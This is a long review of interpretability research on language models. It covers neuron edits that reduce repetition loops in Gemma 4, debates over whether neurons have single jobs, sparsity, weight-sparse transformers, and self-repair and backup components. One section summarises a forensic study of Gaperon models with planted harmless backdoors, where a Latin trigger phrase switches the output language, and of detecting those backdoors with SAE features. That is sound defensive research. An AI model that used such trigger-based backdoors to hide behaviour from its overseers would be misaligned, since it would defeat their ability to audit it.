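### Edits that work almost anywhere

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) found a more extreme example among attention heads. An earlier study had chosen 16 of the 1,024 heads in a seven-billion-parameter model because their activations best separated true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed vector at each of these heads made the model more truthful, while doing the same at random heads often had no noticeable effect. This looks like good evidence that the chosen heads are special.

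The earlier study calculated the vectors from average activations. Wang and Veitch instead used training to find the best edit they could for a given set of heads. With trained edits, 16 random heads often worked as well as the chosen ones, and about as well as fine-tuning all the heads. They then tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five were just as effective, and none of those five had done well in the original search.

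An edit can work even at a neuron that can't have stored the original fact. *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation* (2025) adds one new neuron after the model has learned the fact, and this is enough for most edits, including some that change an answer of about 100 tokens.

In these examples, training or the researcher supplies new information, and the edited location only has to pass it on. Zeroing a neuron adds no new information, and rescaling its output vector reuses a direction the model has already learned, so these edits have less freedom to create a new behaviour. But researchers regain some of that freedom if they try many neurons, layers and multipliers and keep whatever works.

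### Repetition loops in Gemma 4

Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, searched for simple edits of this kind in four of Google's Gemma 4 models. These models often start repeating themselves when asked for a long list. When the smallest model, E2B, was asked to list the 88 constellations, its first 47 entries were mostly correct, and then it wrote "Volans" 41 times. Other responses repeated a short phrase until they reached the length limit.

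The search had four steps:

1. Record an answer that ends in a loop.
2. Set one layer's attention or MLP output to zero, see how far the probability of the loop's next token moves, and repeat this for every layer.
3. Rank the neurons in promising layers by gradient times activation, using the log probability of that token as the metric.
4. Edit the highest-ranked neurons' output vectors, generate complete answers, and keep an edit that reduces loops without lowering benchmark scores much.

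The 26B model needed a different version because it is a mixture of experts. Each of its layers has 128 small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The researchers looked for experts that this model used much more often inside a loop than before it.

The researchers developed the edits on eight prompts and then tested them on six others, running each prompt eight times with thinking (reasoning the model writes before its answer) and eight times without.

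| Model | Edit | Loops on development prompts | Loops on held-out prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | One layer 10 neuron × −0.8, one layer 12 neuron × 3 | 13 → 0 | 6 → 1 |
| E4B | Three layer 18 neurons zeroed | 14 → 2 | 18 → 2 |
| 31B | 1,062 layer 36 neurons zeroed | 14 → 1 | 13 → 3 |
| 26B | Three of 3,840 experts switched off | 10 → 3 | 9 → 6 |
| Total | | 51 → 6 of 512 | 46 → 12 of 384 |

A program counted the loops by looking for repeated phrases at the end of an answer or identical consecutive entries in a list. On 81 answers that people also judged, it caught 36 of the 44 repetitive ones and wrongly flagged five others.

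### What the held-out prompts tested

Lazaridis and colleagues fixed the edits before generating any answers to the six held-out prompts, so they couldn't tune the edits to them. But four of the prompts were rewordings of development prompts, and all the loops came from these four. The other two, on the US states and the chemical elements, never caused a loop with or without the edits. The test therefore covers new wording and new random seeds, but gives little evidence about new tasks.

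The number of prompts also limits the result's precision. Taking into account that answers to the same prompt tend to be similar, the researchers estimated an overall reduction of 8.9 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.8 to 18.0. The interval for each model separately included zero.

The single-neuron edit that gives the paper its title did much worse than the two-neuron version, which produced the drop from 46 to 12 in the table. Multiplying the layer 10 neuron's output vector by −1 removed all 13 of E2B's loops on the development prompts. On the held-out prompts, it stopped five of the six loops but started three new ones, leaving four.

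### Random edits also reduce loops

For each model, the researchers made five random edits to the same layers, with the same number of neurons or experts and the same operations. These are the loops in 48 held-out answers:

| Model | Thinking | Unedited | Chosen edit | Random edits: average (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | On | 0 | 1 | 0.6 (0–2) |
| E2B | Off | 6 | 0 | 4.0 (3–5) |
| E4B | On | 9 | 2 | 6.4 (4–8) |
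| E4B | Off | 9 | 0 | 8.2 (7–10) |
| 26B | On | 5 | 2 | 2.4 (1–4) |
| 26B | Off | 4 | 4 | 3.2 (2–5) |
| 31B | On | 13 | 3 | 8.4 (5–11) |
| 31B | Off | 0 | 0 | 0.2 (0–1) |

The chosen edit beat all five random edits for E4B with and without thinking, for E2B without thinking, and for 31B with thinking. Its result was within the random range for 26B and for E2B with thinking. 31B without thinking had no loops to remove.

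The random edits are a better comparison than the unedited model because they often reduced loops too. For 31B with thinking, zeroing 1,062 random neurons lowered the count from 13 to an average of 8.4, almost half the reduction from the chosen edit. For 26B with thinking, switching off three random experts worked nearly as well as switching off the chosen three, so most of that reduction did not depend on which experts were chosen.

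With only five random edits for comparison, an edit no better than random would still beat all five one time in six. The random neurons match the chosen ones in number and layer but not in how active they are, so the chosen edits may simply have been larger changes.

*Repetition Neurons* (2024), an earlier study, had a similar problem when inducing repetition. Activating neurons associated with repetition made models repeat themselves more often than activating random neurons did, but the random neurons also caused many repetitions. Repetition may just be easy to cause or disrupt.

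### Rankings that change from one loop to the next

Lazaridis and colleagues ranked neurons using very few recorded loops, so they checked whether other loops gave the same ranking. They recorded six looping answers from each of E4B and 31B and repeated the attribution. In all 12 cases, the layer with the strongest ablation effect was not the layer they had chosen to edit.

The neuron rankings within the edited layer varied a lot too, even between loops on the same prompt:

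| Model | Rank correlation, same prompt | Top-100 overlap, same prompt | Top-100 overlap, different prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| E4B | 0.056 | 0.097 | 0.081 |
| 31B | 0.122 | 0.205 | 0.198 |

An overlap of 1 would mean that both sets contained the same 100 neurons. These overlaps are low, but higher than chance. E4B has 10,240 neurons per layer, so two random sets of 100 would have an overlap of only about 0.01. The sets probably contain a few neurons that matter in many loops and many more that matter in only one. Using the same prompt barely increased the overlap, so most of the variation doesn't come from the subject of the list.

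For 31B, the researchers combined the top 1,000 neurons from a loop about the TV series *Firefly* with the top 100 from a loop about *The Wire*. With thinking on, zeroing the combined set removed all 13 loops on the development prompts, while zeroing only the neurons that ranked highly for both left 9 to 11. According to the researchers, this is because different prompts lead to different loops, which depend on partly different neurons. But the shared sets had only 10 to 33 neurons, so their small size could also explain the weaker effect.

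This instability makes it hard to argue that attribution found *the* neurons responsible for looping. Lazaridis and colleagues use attribution only to suggest candidates, then judge which edits work from complete answers. This is a sensible way to use an unreliable ranking, because a bad candidate only means running another test.

### The layer that writes the word and the layer to edit

In E2B, the best place to stop the loop was different from the place where it was easiest to see. At one point in a constellation loop, the model gave "Scor", the start of "Scorpius", a probability of 0.99997. Zeroing the layer 13 MLP lowered this to 0.017, and zeroing the layer 14 attention or the layer 15 MLP lowered it almost to zero. Zeroing other layers had little effect.

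But editing neurons in those layers didn't work well. Zeroing neurons in layer 15, for example, made the model settle on a different constellation. The researchers found the layer 10 neuron by editing neurons in every layer from 8 to 20 and counting loops in complete answers. Zeroing that neuron at the "Scor" position changed the probability by less than 0.0001.

Lazaridis and colleagues think the neuron gradually leads the model into the loop by giving it a small push at each of hundreds of tokens. This is plausible, but the single-position test could also have missed a fairly large effect. When a probability is 0.99997, lowering the token's logit by 1 only reduces it to 0.99992. A difference between two logits would have been a better metric because it doesn't flatten out as the probability approaches 1.

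The need for a negative multiplier also makes it less clear how much the model depends on this neuron. Zeroing the three strongest loop-promoting neurons in layer 10 still left 4 of the 13 loops, with the model stuck on various constellation names. Multiplying one neuron by −0.8 changes its contribution 1.8 times as much as zeroing it does, so the edit may work by pushing against the loop rather than by removing its cause.

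### Fewer loops without more finished answers

The held-out answers stopped at 1,536 tokens. When the researchers allowed 4,000 or 8,000 tokens on three difficult prompts, the two larger models often failed in another way. They kept doubting and correcting the same entry, such as the title of one episode of *The Wire*, until they ran out of tokens.

| Outcome in 48 answers | 31B unedited | 31B edited | 26B unedited | 26B edited |
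|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition loop | 26 | 12 | 17 | 10 |
| Endless self-correction | 6 | 26 | 17 | 29 |
| Finished | 16 | 10 | 14 | 9 |

The edits roughly halved the loops, but fewer answers finished, so the edits mostly changed how the models failed. The researchers suspect that the models don't know some of the facts precisely enough, and removing neurons can't supply a missing episode title.

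E2B's edit also reduced the share of correct entries the model produced on held-out prompts with a fixed list of answers, from 79.5 to 69.5 per cent. E4B is the most convincing case, because its three-neuron edit beat every random edit and its lists stayed about as complete as before. General benchmarks showed no statistically detectable harm for any of the models, although the tests weren't precise enough to rule out a drop of a few points.

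### Detecting a backdoor without controlling it

Finding a learned feature also doesn't guarantee that it can be used to control a behaviour. Gaperon is a family of French and English models with harmless backdoors. If an English prompt ends with a particular Latin phrase, the model continues in French, and another phrase switches it to German. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on these models and looked for features that were active on the trigger phrase but not on ordinary text or translation requests.

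They then tested the features in two ways. They removed them from prompts that contained the trigger, and added them to prompts that didn't. These are the best results for the French trigger at layer 15 of the eight-billion-parameter model, where a detection score of 1 is perfect:

| Where the SAE was trained | Detection score | French answers after adding a feature | Drop in French answers after removing features |
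|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| MLP output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| Residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |

Features from all three places could detect the trigger perfectly, but only residual-stream features gave much control over the language. This contrast is large, though the best scores in a row can come from different SAEs.

For the German trigger, removing residual-stream features at this layer cut German answers from 92 per cent to zero, but adding a feature never produced German. Antoun and colleagues suggest that this is because the model had limited training in German. The features could also be necessary but not sufficient, as each neuron is when an output needs two neurons together.

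A feature with a high gradient score didn't always control whether the model answered in French, either. In the last layer's residual stream, three features were often among the 20 with the largest gradient-times-activation scores, two of them on 92 per cent of prompts. Adding any of them produced French at most 3 per cent of the time. Removing all three didn't reduce the share of French answers, which went from 71 to 77 per cent.

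An inaccurate gradient is unlikely to explain this, because only the final normalisation and the unembedding come after this point. The features probably did raise the logits of French words. But ranking in the top 20 doesn't show how large that effect was, and the model could evidently still produce French from the rest of the residual stream.

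## Whether single neurons have single jobs

Although an edit can work regardless of what the edited neuron means, a circuit diagram explains something only if a reader can tell what each neuron in it does. In 2023 that looked nearly impossible for language models. OpenAI's project on automatic descriptions found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In autumn 2026 several researchers argued that most neurons are interpretable, and others replied that the new evidence supports a narrower claim.

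### Ninety per cent with one main job

Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that roughly 90 per cent of neuron poles in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs, and about 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. Each neuron has two poles, one for positive activations and one for negative. Cammarata started the OpenAI project that produced the 1.7 per cent figure and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, as do Tigges and colleagues.

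The essay also offers an alternative to superposition as the explanation for neurons that seem to do several unrelated things. Cammarata thinks neurons develop by "recursive generalization", extending what they already detect to related inputs. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", where those two letters never appear together. Someone who saw only the first and last would call the neuron polysemantic. If superposition were the cause, knowing one thing a neuron responds to would barely help you predict the others.

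Part of the evidence comes from image models. Researchers who first studied InceptionV1 found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata made ordinary improvements to the architecture, without changing the model's size or training data, and found 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. If this is right, results on old architectures may not carry over to newer ones. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* could be one such case. It found that principal components, the directions along which a model's activations vary most, explained the image model AlexNet better than neurons did.

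The 90 per cent figure comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata says it depends on what counts as one thing and which activations are too weak to count. One neuron responds to the *Titanic*, but its weaker activations include other voyages and steam engines. An auditor would call it a *Titanic* neuron only if the threshold were high enough to exclude these. Otherwise the description would be vaguer, something about ships and the technology of the period.

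A motivated reader might be able to connect almost any set of passages. The estimate would be more convincing if the same auditors rarely found one main job when shown arbitrary mixtures of texts.

### Sorting firings by their circuits

Tigges and colleagues try to make the answer depend less on a reader's sense of what belongs together. In the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, they trace which earlier neurons drove a given neuron's activation and which later neurons used its output. They call this a subcircuit, and they group similar subcircuits into modes.

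This can give a different answer from sorting the texts. Suppose a neuron is active in both recipes and software manuals. *NeuronScope*, which groups a neuron's activations by meaning, might report two modes. But if the earlier neurons detect a numbered list in both cases, and the later ones promote the next number, the neuron has one computational role. A neuron could also play different roles in two similar passages.

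Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others, but some were polysemantic. These results mainly concern strong activations, because Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence in roughly the top and bottom 3 per cent of their range.

They also had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions, then tested the descriptions in three ways:

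- A judge model used a description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text.
- Activations simulated from the description repaired 73 per cent of the damage from ablating the neuron, as a share of the most that could be repaired.
- A model used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens.

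The 95 per cent is less impressive for neurons that rarely fire. Suppose a neuron fires in 40 of 1,000 passages, and the judge is right 95 per cent of the time both on those 40 and on the other 960. The judge would correctly pick 38 passages and wrongly pick 48. Random text is also an easy comparison, since even a vague description like "American politics" would rule out most of it. The simulation test is harder to pass with a vague description, because it requires the right activations on particular tokens and checks their effect on the model.

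The single-job claim may also depend on the choice of texts. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to Goodfire, suggests trying gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts, strange tokens and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. A neuron could have one job on ordinary web pages and another on inputs like these, which are often the ones safety researchers care about.

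### Learned features that turn out to be neurons

Transcoders, which were meant to replace neurons as the unit of analysis, provide some support for using neurons. A transcoder is trained to imitate an MLP layer, and its basic training objective does not reward features for matching neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* still found many "neuron features", which it defines as features whose input and output directions both closely match those of one neuron.

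In the late layers of the Gemma models, neuron features made up 5.9 per cent of the transcoder's features at one billion parameters and 37.1 per cent at 27 billion. They fire often, so they accounted for 57.9 and 82.8 per cent of all feature activations, respectively. They were much rarer in early layers.

The researchers also checked which features reappeared when they trained a transcoder again from a different random start. In a transcoder with about 32,000 features, 7,600 of the 8,100 neuron features had a close match in the second run, compared with about 2,200 of the other 24,000 or so. This suggests that neuron features reflect something in the original model, while many of the others depend on the particular training run. But other features can also be stable. With a million features, slightly more than half of those that reappeared were not neuron features.

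The same work found a limit similar to the one in the Goodfire results. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features when the researchers compared only the strongest activations, but noticeably harder when they sampled from the whole range.

Neurons also missed very specific concepts. The researchers took 1,500 two-word phrases and looked for the unit that best detected each one. The chosen neurons had an average detection score of 0.988, where 1 is perfect, but the text that activated each neuron most almost never contained its phrase. For transcoder features, that text contained the phrase in 75.6 per cent of cases. A neuron can evidently help distinguish texts with a phrase from texts without it while mainly responding to something else.

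Mixture-of-experts models may do better here because they have many more neurons. In one Gemma 4 model of this type, the chosen neurons matched 20.1 per cent of the phrases.

### Readable, but not *the* neuron for a concept

Shone and Dunlap look at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, L28/N2760 is active and promotes "John" in two prompts on different subjects. One is about a password-cracking tool, which is called John the Ripper, and the other is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automatic description doesn't mention the name.

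In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. Some of this consistency comes from the architecture, because a neuron's output vector is fixed and its direct contribution can only point in that vector's direction or the opposite one. The more informative finding is that people or models can usually interpret that direction as one concept.

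Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, take the more traditional view that each neuron contributes to several features, and does so differently in different contexts. The two views are more compatible than they sound. L28/N2760 has the same direct effect on the output in both prompts, but that effect is part of recalling a piece of software in one and a biblical author in the other. Whether the neuron has one job therefore depends on whether "job" means its direct effect or the task that effect serves.

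The neuron is interpretable in each prompt, but it is *the* "John" neuron only if it is active whenever the model uses the name and the model depends on it rather than on other neurons or attention heads. A description based on cases where the neuron is active can't establish this, because it leaves out the cases where the model produces "John" without it.

The same applies to groups of neurons. Shilov and colleagues found 20,339 prompts on which the full group for vowels after "an" passed their tests, and 99.7 per cent of these ended in "an", so the group is highly specific. But ablating six of its neurons hardly affected some other prompts ending in "an", such as "to give you an", where the model can predict "example" from the familiar phrase.

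### How many neurons a model needs for each token

Tigges and colleagues also tested how many neurons matter at each token. In each layer, they kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the experts the router had chosen, and set the other 92.2 per cent to zero. This raised the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, by 2.9 per cent. A loss of 2.0, for example, would rise to 2.058, and the typical probability of the right next token would fall by about 6 per cent.

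This calculation covered one model and left out part of it. Besides the experts the router picks, the model has a shared expert that processes every token, and the researchers left that untouched. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) found that the model was keeping about 18 per cent of its active neurons when the shared expert was included. The figures fit a shared expert of 512 neurons, since (320 + 512) / (4,096 + 512) is 18 per cent. Ranking all the active neurons together reduced this to 12 per cent for the same loss.

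The study then applied the 2.9 per cent limit to 23 open models. In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose about twentyfold. Other families without experts showed the same pattern:

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
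|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

Some of the increase could come from the limit itself, because larger models usually have a lower loss, and 2.9 per cent of a lower loss is a stricter limit. The counts are also upper bounds, since the strongest activations aren't always the ones that matter most, and a better ranking might need fewer. Still, neither point seems likely to account for a twentyfold rise. Explaining a prediction completely is harder with 286,000 activations than with 14,000, even if the 286,000 are a smaller share of their model.

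Routing in a mixture-of-experts model can make neurons look more selective than they are. If the router sends mostly legal text to one expert, a neuron there may seem to respond only to legal terms because it rarely receives anything else. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. They didn't run this check on the model Goodfire tested, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

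### Few neurons per token, or a small circuit per behaviour

The count of 286,000 neurons per token in Gemma 3 is compatible with the circuit of about 200 units for subject-verb agreement in Llama. Staying within the loss limit requires preserving the model's predictions on all kinds of text, including which verb comes next. The agreement test only requires preserving the preference between two forms of one verb. It also fixes the neurons outside the circuit at their average values, so they still supply whatever the test sentences have in common.

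Conversely, a model can use few neurons on each token without having a small circuit for any behaviour. Suppose it has 10,000 neurons and needs 500 of them for each sentence, and we test one behaviour on 300 sentences. If it needs the same 500 every time, the circuit has 500 neurons. If only 20 are the same each time and the other 480 vary, the model could use all 10,000 across the 300 sentences, even though the sparsity per token is the same in both cases.

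*The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* makes a related distinction between activation sparsity, where each unit is active only occasionally, and circuit sparsity, where most units have no connection to most others. A neuron could be active on one token in a thousand and still affect half the neurons in later layers each time.

The sparsity of the groups that Shilov and colleagues found carries over between prompts, but the groups explained at least one layer's contribution on only about a tenth of new prompts. Requiring a single group to explain at least four layers reduced the share to 8.7 per cent, and requiring twelve reduced it to 3.3 per cent.

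Many of these groups do fairly simple things. A language model sorted them by function and put 42.3 per cent under common phrases, such as "make up", and 19.5 per cent under making a particular token less likely. Only 3.7 per cent were for retrieval and computation. Grammar accounted for 2.9 per cent of the groups but 15.3 per cent of the explained prompts, presumably because almost all text involves it. The labels may be inaccurate, and the method can miss groups that are rare in its data or that work across several token positions. But so far the evidence for small reusable groups is much better for frequent, local patterns than for anything like reasoning.

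### Facts spread over many neurons

Facts are a harder case because each one comes up rarely and a model knows a great many. In BERT, zeroing a fact's few "knowledge neurons" only weakened the right answer. Shone and Dunlap likewise found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, though those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. They conclude that facts are distributed but still readable, which is a weaker claim than that each fact has its own neurons.

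A model could also have neurons for a type of fact, such as who runs a company, regardless of which company it is. In *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for these in two Llama 2 models. For each of 12 relations, they ranked units by how well their activations distinguished questions about that relation from questions about others. They then set the top 3,000 to zero and tested the models on 50 facts with new subjects.

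Zeroing the 3,000 selected units lowered accuracy for most relations, while zeroing 3,000 random units made little difference. The questions were about new subjects, so the selected units must have had something to do with the relation itself. But accuracy fell to zero for only one relation, in one of the models. Liu and colleagues counted the gate-, up- and down-projection outputs separately, so their 3,000 units were not 3,000 MLP neurons in the sense used for the Llama circuits.

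The sets were not exclusive to one relation either. The sets for a person's mother and father shared 2,053 of their 3,000 units, perhaps partly because the questions were often about the same people. More surprisingly, zeroing the units for a star's constellation also hurt answers about which continent a landmark is on. Liu and colleagues suggest that both relations involve location. In other cases, zeroing one relation's units improved accuracy on another, so some of these units normally interfere with answers about the other relation.

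In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) argue that SAE features are better units than knowledge neurons for studying facts. They compared the two in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Removing the features most active on a fact lowered the probability of the right answer by about 85 per cent, roughly 1.9 times the effect of removing knowledge neurons. The features also scored about 0.6 for interpretability in a simulator test, four times the neurons' score.

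The 85 per cent figure is for features of the residual stream after the MLP. That stream also contains everything attention and earlier layers have added, so ablating a single feature there can remove information that no single neuron supplied. Features of the MLP activations are a fairer comparison because they re-express the neurons' own activations. Their effect was only about 10 per cent smaller than that of the residual-stream features, and they were about equally interpretable, so the location doesn't explain most of the gap.

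The way Chen and colleagues removed features could explain more of the difference. They set a feature to zero, rebuilt the activations from the remaining features and put the result back into the model. Because an SAE rebuilds activations imperfectly, this could lower the probability even if no feature were removed. Zeroing a neuron doesn't require rebuilding the activations, so it avoids this problem. To isolate the effect of removing a feature, one would have to measure how much the probability drops when the activations are rebuilt with every feature left in, and subtract that drop.

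That problem doesn't affect the interpretability scores, or their finding that the neurons they had linked to five types of fact were active even when the input contained none of those facts, while the features mostly were not. Tigges and colleagues got results more favourable to neurons, but they used research agents to write the descriptions and concentrated on strong activations. These two studies don't show how much of the disagreement comes from the models, the descriptions or the part of the activation range tested. For someone studying individual facts, learned features still seem the safer choice, despite the extra training and the reconstruction error.

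### Training a model to have small circuits

Another approach is to train a model whose neurons are easier to trace from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, OpenAI researchers trained small models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, so the model is less able to spread a concept over many units.

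The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units that could do it with every other unit fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller in the sparse models than in ordinary models of the same overall capability.

The simplest example decides whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark:

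1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron becomes positive on either kind of opening quote. Another becomes positive on a double quote and negative on a single one.
2. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron to find the opening quote and copies the value of the second to the end of the string.
3. That value determines which closing quote the model predicts.

The whole circuit has 9 connections and 12 nodes, which include neurons, attention channels, and the points where units read from or write to the residual stream. Its main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so checking all of them is realistic.

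Understanding a circuit in this much detail also let the researchers predict mistakes. Another circuit computes a list's nesting depth by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. In a very long list, the average should become too small. The model did fail on long nested lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability. The successful prediction is stronger evidence than a plausible label because it could easily have been wrong.

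Small circuits don't guarantee that every neuron has one job. Some nodes responded to only one concept on the task but to more than one on the wider training data, and for harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also did other things. The connections seem easier to interpret. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights in such models had an understandable role, far more than in the ordinary model Pythia-70M. This matters because, as Turner and colleagues point out, even perfectly interpretable units can have large weights between them that do nothing useful.

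Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability, and the researchers had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They don't expect the method to produce frontier models. They suggest building a series of interpretable models up to about the level of GPT-3, or training a sparse model to imitate an existing model on a narrow task. In early tests of the second idea, they changed a "quote type" unit in the sparse model and translated the change into the ordinary model's activations, which made that model much more likely to choose the other quotation mark.

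A replication on short stories, *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, also found smaller circuits in most cases but raised doubts about what their units do. One unit was negative on female names when everything outside the circuit was removed, but positive on male names in the complete model. Another distinguished questions from statements only in the reduced model. The paper attributes this to the search for the smallest circuit rather than to weight-sparse training itself, since a search that rewards only size and accuracy can give a unit a job it doesn't normally have.

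## Redundancy, rival circuits and chance findings

A circuit that can do a task by itself isn't necessarily how the complete model does it. Neurons that the model relies on can also look unimportant if other parts of the model make up for their loss. And in a search over hundreds of thousands of neurons, some of the best scores may be due to chance.

### When later layers make up for the loss

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and so might teach a network to cope with missing parts. They also found that late MLP layers suppress the score of the most likely token. If an ablation lowers that score, these layers presumably suppress it less, which would hide some of the damage.

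Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads on ordinary text, in models of several families and sizes. On average, later components restored only part of the lost effect, but the amount varied a lot between prompts and was sometimes more than the head had contributed. Part of the repair came from the final normalisation, whose scaling factor changes when a head is missing, and part from small sets of MLP neurons.

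A small ablation effect doesn't show that a component is irrelevant, because other components may compensate for its loss. The best-documented case is GPT-2 Small's circuit for working out who received an object, in which three attention heads help copy the right name to the output. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that ablating all three changes the logit difference, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Someone who ablated only the three main heads would wrongly conclude that they account for about a tenth of the model's preference for the right name. Ablating all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

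### Backups and counterweights

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that a later "backup" component is usually already counteracting the earlier one in the undamaged model. In their view, ablating the earlier component removes what the later one was counteracting, rather than switching the later one on.

Suppose an early neuron contributes c to the metric, and a later neuron contributes 2 − 0.4c:

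| Early neuron | Later neuron | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (normal) | 0 | 5 |
| 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 0 (ablated) | 2 | 2 |

Ablating the later neuron alone changes nothing, so it looks irrelevant. Ablating the early neuron alone lowers the metric by 3, and ablating both lowers it by 5. A dormant backup would give the same results, but here the later neuron responds linearly to the early one throughout. Only the middle row can distinguish the two explanations, because a dormant backup would stay at zero until the early neuron fell below some level.

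Ahmad and colleagues studied these intermediate values in four models that judged whether factual statements were true. In Llama 3 8B, a single MLP neuron, L18/N11065, accounted for about 53 per cent of the model's preference for the right verdict. The researchers moved such neurons step by step from their value on one statement towards their value on its opposite, and measured the contributions of 81 later neurons and other fixed directions. Of these contributions, 68 changed reliably with the early neuron, with 52 opposing its effect and 16 reinforcing it. Lines fitted to three of the steps predicted the steps in between fairly well, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model.

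This is good evidence against a sudden switch, at least within the normal range of activations. The ratio of 52 to 16 may not be typical, because Ahmad and colleagues picked directions that promote or suppress words for "true" and "false".

Their method also gives a way to compare ablations. They define a dose of 1 as the neuron's normal value, −1 as its counterfactual value and 0 as the midpoint. The neuron in the earlier example has an activation of 3.2 on plural subjects and 2.8 on singular ones, so its activation at dose λ is 3.0 + 0.2λ. Mean ablation is then a dose of 0 and counterfactual ablation a dose of −1, but zero ablation is a dose of −15, far beyond the range in which the straight lines hold.

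### Scoring again after removing the first set

Whichever explanation is right, scores computed on the intact model can miss these components. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as a component that does nothing, so any score based only on those three numbers would be the same for both.

To address this, they measure each candidate's ablation effect twice, once in the intact model and once with the main set removed, and rank candidates by how much the effect grew. In GPT-2 Small, this ranking placed a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best score from the intact model. As a control, they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage. The 94 per cent figure fell to 40 per cent, so the ranking depends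 on which heads are missing and not just on how badly the model is damaged.

They tested attention heads. Ablating every neuron twice would take far too long, but a gradient score computed before and after the removal did almost as well, at 93.8 per cent, and would be practical for neurons.

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) used a simpler version of this check. In each of four models, the researchers removed every connection in the circuit they had found and repeated the attribution on what was left. They found no strong, compact replacement. They note that the search could have missed a backup that is spread over many connections or shows up only on different data.

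### Several sets of neurons for one fact

Redundancy may also affect "knowledge neurons". Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Cracking Factual Knowledge*, grouped each fact's neurons by the strength of the connections between them and kept the groups that could express the fact by themselves. In GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B, the probability of the right answer fell by less than 20 per cent as long as one group remained active, and by about 40 to 60 per cent when the researchers suppressed every group. They call these groups degenerate, a term from biology, because each one can also help store other facts and so is more than a spare copy.

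If this is right, ablating one group at a time would make all of them look unimportant. But the same pattern can arise without any redundancy, because probabilities flatten out when a model is confident. Suppose the right answer leads its only rival by 4 logits, and each of three groups contributes 1.3 of them:

| Groups suppressed | Lead in logits | Probability | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
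| 0 | 4.0 | 98% | |
| 1 | 2.7 | 94% | 5% |
| 2 | 1.4 | 80% | 18% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 52% | 47% |

Each group's contribution stays the same whatever happens to the others, but the probability drops sharply only at the end. Measuring the logit difference would show whether the groups replace one another.

### Many circuits that pass the same test

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether the usual tests can single out one explanation. They used networks small enough to check every candidate. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. In it, they found 85 subnetworks that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each subnetwork had, on average, 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates.

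As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Preferring the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation. Networks that learned several tasks at once had fewer explanations, up to about four tasks. Language models learn many tasks, so they might also have fewer explanations, but Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their toy networks differ drastically from real ones.

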